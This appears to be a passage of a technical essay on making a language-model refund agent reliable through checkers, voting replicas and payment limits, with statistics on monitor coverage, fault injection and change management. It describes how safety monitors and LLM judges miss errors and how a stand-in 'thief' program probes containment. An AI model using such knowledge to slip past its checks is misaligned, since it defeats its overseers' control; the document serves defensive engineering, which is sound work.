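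Foerster and colleagues tested separation on 109 tasks of this kind that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without it. With separation, the agent solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Better planning models may narrow this gap, but some tasks don't fit the design at all. For example, if the instruction is "do what the supplier's email asks", the untrusted text has to determine the actions.

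An engineer can sometimes restrict the agent's environment instead. A coding agent can be allowed to do anything inside a copy of the code, with no passwords or network access, as long as somebody reviews the changes before they reach the real system. This doesn't work for an assistant that manages someone's email and bank account, because it has to act on the real ones. The owner can still limit the loss by giving it a separate bank account that holds only as much money as they can afford to lose.

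## Showing that the assumption holds

After choosing a failure assumption, the engineer has to show that the finished system satisfies it. What needs evidence depends on the design.

| Design | What needs evidence | Source of the evidence | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-silent component | The coverage of the agent together with its checker | Failures compared with the correct results | Keep failing in the same ways |
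| Voting | A working voter, and replicas that rarely make the same mistake | Tests of the voter's code, and shared errors counted on real requests | Be right in most replicas on each request |
| Containment | The limits and permissions, with no way around them | Code review and attempts to break through | Nothing |

As the shop relies more on containment, it needs less evidence about the model and more about the parts around it. Supporting a coverage claim requires examining hundreds or thousands of failures, and that evidence no longer supports the claim once the model changes. A refund limit depends on a few dozen lines of code that an engineer can read in an hour.

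### How many failures a coverage claim takes

Suppose the shop examines n failures and finds that the component signalled all of them. If the true coverage were c, the probability of this result would be cⁿ. The shop can claim a coverage of at least c with 95% confidence once cⁿ is 0.05 or less, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c).

At a coverage of 0.855, the lowest in the table, one checked agent sends out as few wrong refunds as three independent replicas. The last column assumes that the agent fails on 5% of tasks.

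| Coverage to claim | Failures needed if none was unsignalled | Failures needed if one was unsignalled | Tasks needed if none was unsignalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.855 | 20 | 31 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 59,900 |

Someone has to check every task to find the unsignalled failures. At five minutes each, 400 tasks take 33 hours, 5,980 take about 500 hours, and 59,900 take about 5,000 hours.

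A good component can easily fail the smallest test, which requires 20 signalled failures in a row. If its true coverage is 0.9, its chance of passing is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. To have an 80% chance of showing that its coverage is at least 0.855, the shop needs about 340 failures, or 6,800 tasks. The shop should fix the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good can pass a component whose coverage is too low.

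These counts are valid only if the failures are independent and come from the same mix of requests as future failures. Running one difficult request 50 times gives good evidence about that request but very little about others. A claim about partial refunds also needs its own sample of partial refunds.

The shop could measure wrong refunds directly instead of measuring coverage. If it finds none in N tasks, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/N. This saves no work. If an agent fails on 5% of tasks and has a coverage of 0.99, it sends out wrong results on 0.05% of tasks. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 6,000 tasks, the same as before. To support a strong claim with fewer tasks, the shop has to make failures happen more often.

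### Fault injection as evidence

Hardware engineers test assumptions about how a component fails by causing faults themselves. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, tested Delta-4, whose designers assumed that the network controllers would fail only by crashing. In each experiment, on a network of four computers, the researchers forced up to three pins on the chips of one controller to zero or one. They recorded whether the controller removed itself from the network and whether the other computers kept communicating correctly. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly 70 days in total.

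The researchers left out injected faults that never caused an error, since those don't test the protection. The final version of the network failed to tolerate 18 of the remaining 4,019 faults, so its coverage was 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. An early version had reached only 85.02%. Some faults in one controller had also pushed healthy computers off the network. The designers used these results to correct the software and improve the controller's self-checks.

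Small uncertainties in coverage have large effects on reliability. Arlat and colleagues estimated that the final network would run 500 to 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure, depending on how much harm they assumed when a fault disconnected several computers. Taking the confidence limits into account widened the range to 400 to 4,000.

The shop can also inject faults by making the payment service return errors, removing rows from an order, or altering the agent's proposals just before they reach the checker. Altering proposals is the fastest. A script can inflate 3,000 refund amounts in a minute, and a checker that compares each amount with the order record will probably stop them all. By the formula, this demonstrates a coverage of 0.999, but only for inflated amounts. Real failures also include refunds for vases that customers broke themselves, and the same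 checker would approve those refunds.

Arlat and colleagues therefore recommend choosing injected faults and test tasks that match those the system is expected to meet in operation. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, examine when this is possible. To test protection against cosmic rays, engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults then arrive faster but in the same mix, so the measured coverage should carry over to normal use. Nobody has a comparable way to speed up design faults in software. If the mix of faults or tasks changes, coverage can in principle take any value between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini consider these extremes unlikely, but want anyone who applies a measured coverage to a new setting to justify doing so.

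A language model's mistakes are more like design faults than like hardware faults caused by cosmic rays. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests with broken tools, coverage ranged from 37% to 86% depending on the type of fault, so a tester could get almost any figure in between by changing the mix. The shop can check its injected faults against real ones by measuring coverage separately on a few hundred old requests that the agent got wrong without injected faults. If the two figures disagree, it should rely on the one from real failures and use injection only to find bugs.

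Popov and Strigini also describe an error in combining results from different task types: weighting each type by its share of requests instead of its share of failures. In the earlier example, coverage was 95% for full refunds and 45% for partial ones, or 75% overall. If full refunds make up 80% of requests, weighting by requests would give 85% instead.

Even a long record of signalled failures doesn't limit what an attacker can do, because an attacker looks for the one input in a thousand that causes an unsignalled failure and then sends it every time. Hiring people to attack the agent is still useful because each successful attack exposes a weakness, but a month without one doesn't establish a failure rate.

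### Testing the checker and the agent together

Popov and Strigini show why a checker has to be measured again when the agent changes. A checker's coverage is an average over the wrong outputs it receives, and the component it checks determines which outputs those are. Even a bug fix can make the system worse if it removes an error that the checker always caught and introduces one that it misses.

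*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) measured how a safety monitor's effectiveness changed as the system it monitored was trained. In a simulation, a neural network drove a car while a separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, first without the monitor and then by replaying the same trips with it. In the lightest traffic, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.95 per kilometre for the first version to 0.29 for the last, and the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%.

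In traffic with twice as many vehicles, a safer driver even made a more dangerous car.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of the remaining crashes. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by an average of 39% across all traffic levels. Terrosi and colleagues used a poorly trained car that crashed far more often than any real one. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and don't estimate how common it is. They conclude that engineers have to test the whole system after every change to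 the learned part.

Language models that check other models show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge the answers of all 15 without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

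A better judge didn't solve the problem. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a 7-billion-parameter judge did. These models are now old, and a current judge would probably catch more of the errors in this test. But the shop's next agent will also be stronger, so the shop can't assume that judges will catch up with agents.

Suppose the shop replaces its agent with one that fails on 300 requests a month instead of 500, and the checker's coverage falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Wrong refunds rise from 50 to 60, but the monthly cost falls slightly, from $11,050 to $10,650, because clerks handle fewer stops. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the shop has promised. If it has promised at most 50 wrong refunds a month, the checker needs a coverage of at least 0.833 with the new agent.

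### Pairing the model with a part that may be perfect

Coverage is hard to establish because a checker may fail on exactly the requests that the agent gets wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this difficulty for one kind of design. Its argument began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and engineers might reasonably believe its design has no faults.

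Littlewood and Rushby call a part "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Let A be the complex part and B the simple one. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The system fails on a request only if both A and B fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary between requests. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular request.

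The two probabilities can then be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails on a request) × P(B is imperfect).

The argument has several conditions. Either part must be able to make the outcome safe by itself. B has to be simple enough for its developers to verify thoroughly, preferably with a mathematical proof, and a single critical failure in testing ends the claim. The engineer must also account separately for causes that affect both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement. If C is the probability of a common cause, the limit becomes

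C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Littlewood and Rushby give an example with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that A fails, 1 in 100 that B is imperfect, and 1 in 100,000 for failures from common causes. The system then fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 requests. Testing can support the figure for A, but experts judge the figure for B from the proofs, tests and reviews. If both figures improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but common causes would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

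For the shop, A is the agent and B is the code at the payment service that blocks any refund above the price paid. Suppose the agent proposes such a refund on 0.2% of requests, or 20 times a month. The engineers put the chance of any flaw in the code at 1%, and they expect a wrong price in the order record to defeat both parts on 1 request in 100,000. The limit is

0.00001 + 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00003,

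or 0.3 overpayments a month. This is an average over what the engineers don't know. If the code is perfect, only the wrong records matter, and the shop will see about one overpayment in ten months. If it is flawed, there could be 20 every month. The shop will learn which is true soon after launch, so the cap on total refunds should be tight at first.

The multiplication applies only to missed failures. The blocking code can raise a false alarm whatever the agent does, so false alarms need separate evidence. They cost the shop $6 each but can be dangerous elsewhere. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

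That monitor worked exactly as specified, so proving its code correct would not have helped. A monitor can only be perfect at checking a particular condition, and that condition may be a poor sign of the danger. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the condition directly from the safety goals of the whole system. "No refund exceeds the price paid" is a good condition because it rules out the loss itself. "The agent looked up the order before issuing the refund" is weaker, because an agent can look up the order and then refund ten times the price.

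### Why two good models do not qualify

Suppose the shop uses a second language model as B, and both models are right on 95% of test requests. The second model failed some of those requests, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The formula then gives a limit of 5%, the same as for the first model alone.

The second model will prevent some failures, but the shop can't calculate how many from the two scores. Littlewood and Rushby give the probability that two such parts fail together as the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same requests are difficult for both. Suppose each model fails on 1% of easy requests and 41% of hard ones, and one request in ten is hard. Each fails on 5% overall. Within each group the failures are independent, so both models fail on

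0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169

of all requests. That is 1.7%, almost seven times the 0.25% that multiplying the two scores would give.

Voting replicas need the same kind of evidence, and the most direct way to get it is to run the vote on requests with known answers. After 2,995 requests without a wrong majority, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong majorities is at most 0.1%. It doesn't have to assume that the replicas are independent, because the test includes any errors they share. The voter needs only ordinary software tests, including cases with ties, missing votes and late votes.

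A long record without shared failures does not rule one out. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a China Airlines flight in June 2020 on which all three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other failure of this type.

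Using a fail-silent component with a spare also requires evidence that the two will fail independently. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with identical software. Both shut down because of the same numeric overflow, and the rocket was lost. The designers had intended each unit to shut down on an error, but their design had no protection against both shutting down at once.

### Evidence for the limits

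To test containment, the shop can replace the model with a program written to steal. The program has the agent's permissions and tries every output channel on the list. It requests refunds above the purchase price, sends two simultaneous requests for the last $400 under the cap, tries to open another customer's order, and calls the payment service without going through the checker. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and any success is a flaw to fix. Engineers should also read the code and the list of permissions, because the program only tries attacks that somebody thought of.

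This test doesn't involve the model, so the model's benchmark scores are irrelevant and the results remain valid when the shop changes models. Attack success rates from public competitions, however low, aren't evidence here either.

The maximum loss also depends on how quickly somebody stops the attack. With its caps and a 24-hour hold, the shop expects to lose at most $40,000 if an attack starts on Friday evening and somebody stops it on Monday morning. The shop needs to test that estimate with a drill. It can start a harmless simulated attack one Friday without warning the clerks, and measure how long somebody takes to switch the agent off. If nobody notices until Tuesday, the shop has to lower the caps or make the alarm louder.

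### What standards and law ask for

Standards for conventional software already account for shared failures. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the aviation software standard DO-178C allows designers to use several versions of a program, but states that errors made before the versions diverge, for example in shared requirements, can affect all of them. It also states that designers normally count the use of multiple versions as additional protection on top of the standard's other activities, because the degree of difference between versions usually can't be measured. The general safety standard IEC 61508 requires an analysis of common causes of failure and effective protection against any that are credible. It gives no formula for combining protective techniques, because too many factors affect the result.

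Aviation guidance also accepts weaker evidence for a complex part when the evidence for a simple part is strict. Littlewood and Rushby report that under the guidelines of the time, a system at the most demanding level, A, could consist of a main part developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A. Under the same approach, the shop would put most of its testing effort into the payment limits.

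Guidance specific to AI is less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on using AI in safety-critical equipment. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The second case resembles a language model whose output passes through ordinary payment code.

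A technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for methods and architectures in both arrangements, to be used together with existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the document also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

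Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require those systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It also requires protection against outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour, for instance with manipulated training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't specify a coverage figure or a number of replicas. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not shop refunds, so the refund agent probably falls outside these rules. An agent that decided who may pay in instalments might be covered.

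### What to log

Evidence from before launch describes the system on the day of the test. To notice when it no longer applies, the shop should record for every request:

- the versions of the model, instructions, tools, checker and refund policy
- the customer's message and everything the tools returned
- the agent's proposal, and the checker's decision with its reason
- the payment itself, taken from the payment service's own log
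- anything that happened later, such as a complaint, a returned parcel or a clerk's correction

Complaints reveal only some failures, because few customers complain about receiving too much. The shop therefore needs to audit a random sample of the refunds and refusals that passed the checker. With the checker in place, about 50 of 9,075 delivered results a month are wrong, so a sample of 300 contains one or two. If the shop investigated whenever it found five or more, it would raise a false alarm in about one month in 37. The shop would notice a doubling of wrong results in only about one month in four, but would almost certainly notice a tenfold increase. At $6 a case, the audit costs $1,800 a month.

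### Signs that the assumption has failed

For a fail-silent design, the clearest sign that the assumption has failed is more unsignalled wrong results than the measured coverage allows. A sudden fall in the number of stops also needs investigation. If the checker normally stops 925 requests a month and now stops 300, the agent may have improved, or the checker may have stopped working. The shop can test whether the checker still works by sending it a few proposals with known errors every day. A payment with no matching approval from the checker is more serious, because it means something has bypassed the check.

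Comparing replicas' votes gives a sign of whether they fail independently, even when the right answers aren't known. If three replicas each fail independently on 5% of requests, at least one of them disagrees with the others on about 14% of requests. If half of their failures have a common cause, the figure is about 7%. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean that the replicas are making the same mistakes or that they are making fewer mistakes, and the shop needs a few labelled requests to find out which.

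A single payment above a limit disproves the claim of containment. An earlier warning is that the agent reaches a limit night after night, since legitimate demand seldom comes to exactly the same amount each time.

### Why changes void the measurement

A new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool changes which requests the agent gets wrong, and therefore changes coverage. It is hard to predict whether coverage will rise or fall, as in the simulated car example. In the process Vardal (2024) describes for autonomous systems, engineers respond to a change by assessing its impact, retraining the model, rebuilding its monitors and updating the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. For the refund agent, the evidence affected depends on the type of change.

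| Change | Coverage of agent and checker | Shared errors of replicas | Payment limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Measure again | Measure again | Still valid |
| New instructions | Measure again | Measure again | Still valid |
| New tool for the agent | Measure again | Measure again | Test the new output channel |
| New refund policy | Update the checker, then measure again | Measure again | Check that the limits still fit |
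| New payment service | Measure again | Still valid if the replicas don't use it | Test everything again |

Remeasuring on live requests is slow because the shop sees only about 500 failures a month. Even if clerks examined every request, collecting 299 failures would take 18 days and collecting 2,995 would take six months. A shop that changes its model twice a year could not support a coverage of 0.999 from live requests before the next change made the figure out of date. It can save time by keeping a library of old requests with known answers and running each new version on them before launch. It should add new cases regularly and keep some of them from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the instructions until the agent passes those cases.

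During the first weeks after a change, the shop can require a clerk's approval for every refund the new version proposes, or lower the caps and raise them again as evidence accumulates. If the new version does badly, the shop can return to the old one as long as the provider still offers it. The old measurement then applies only if the instructions, tools and mix of requests are also the same as when it was made.
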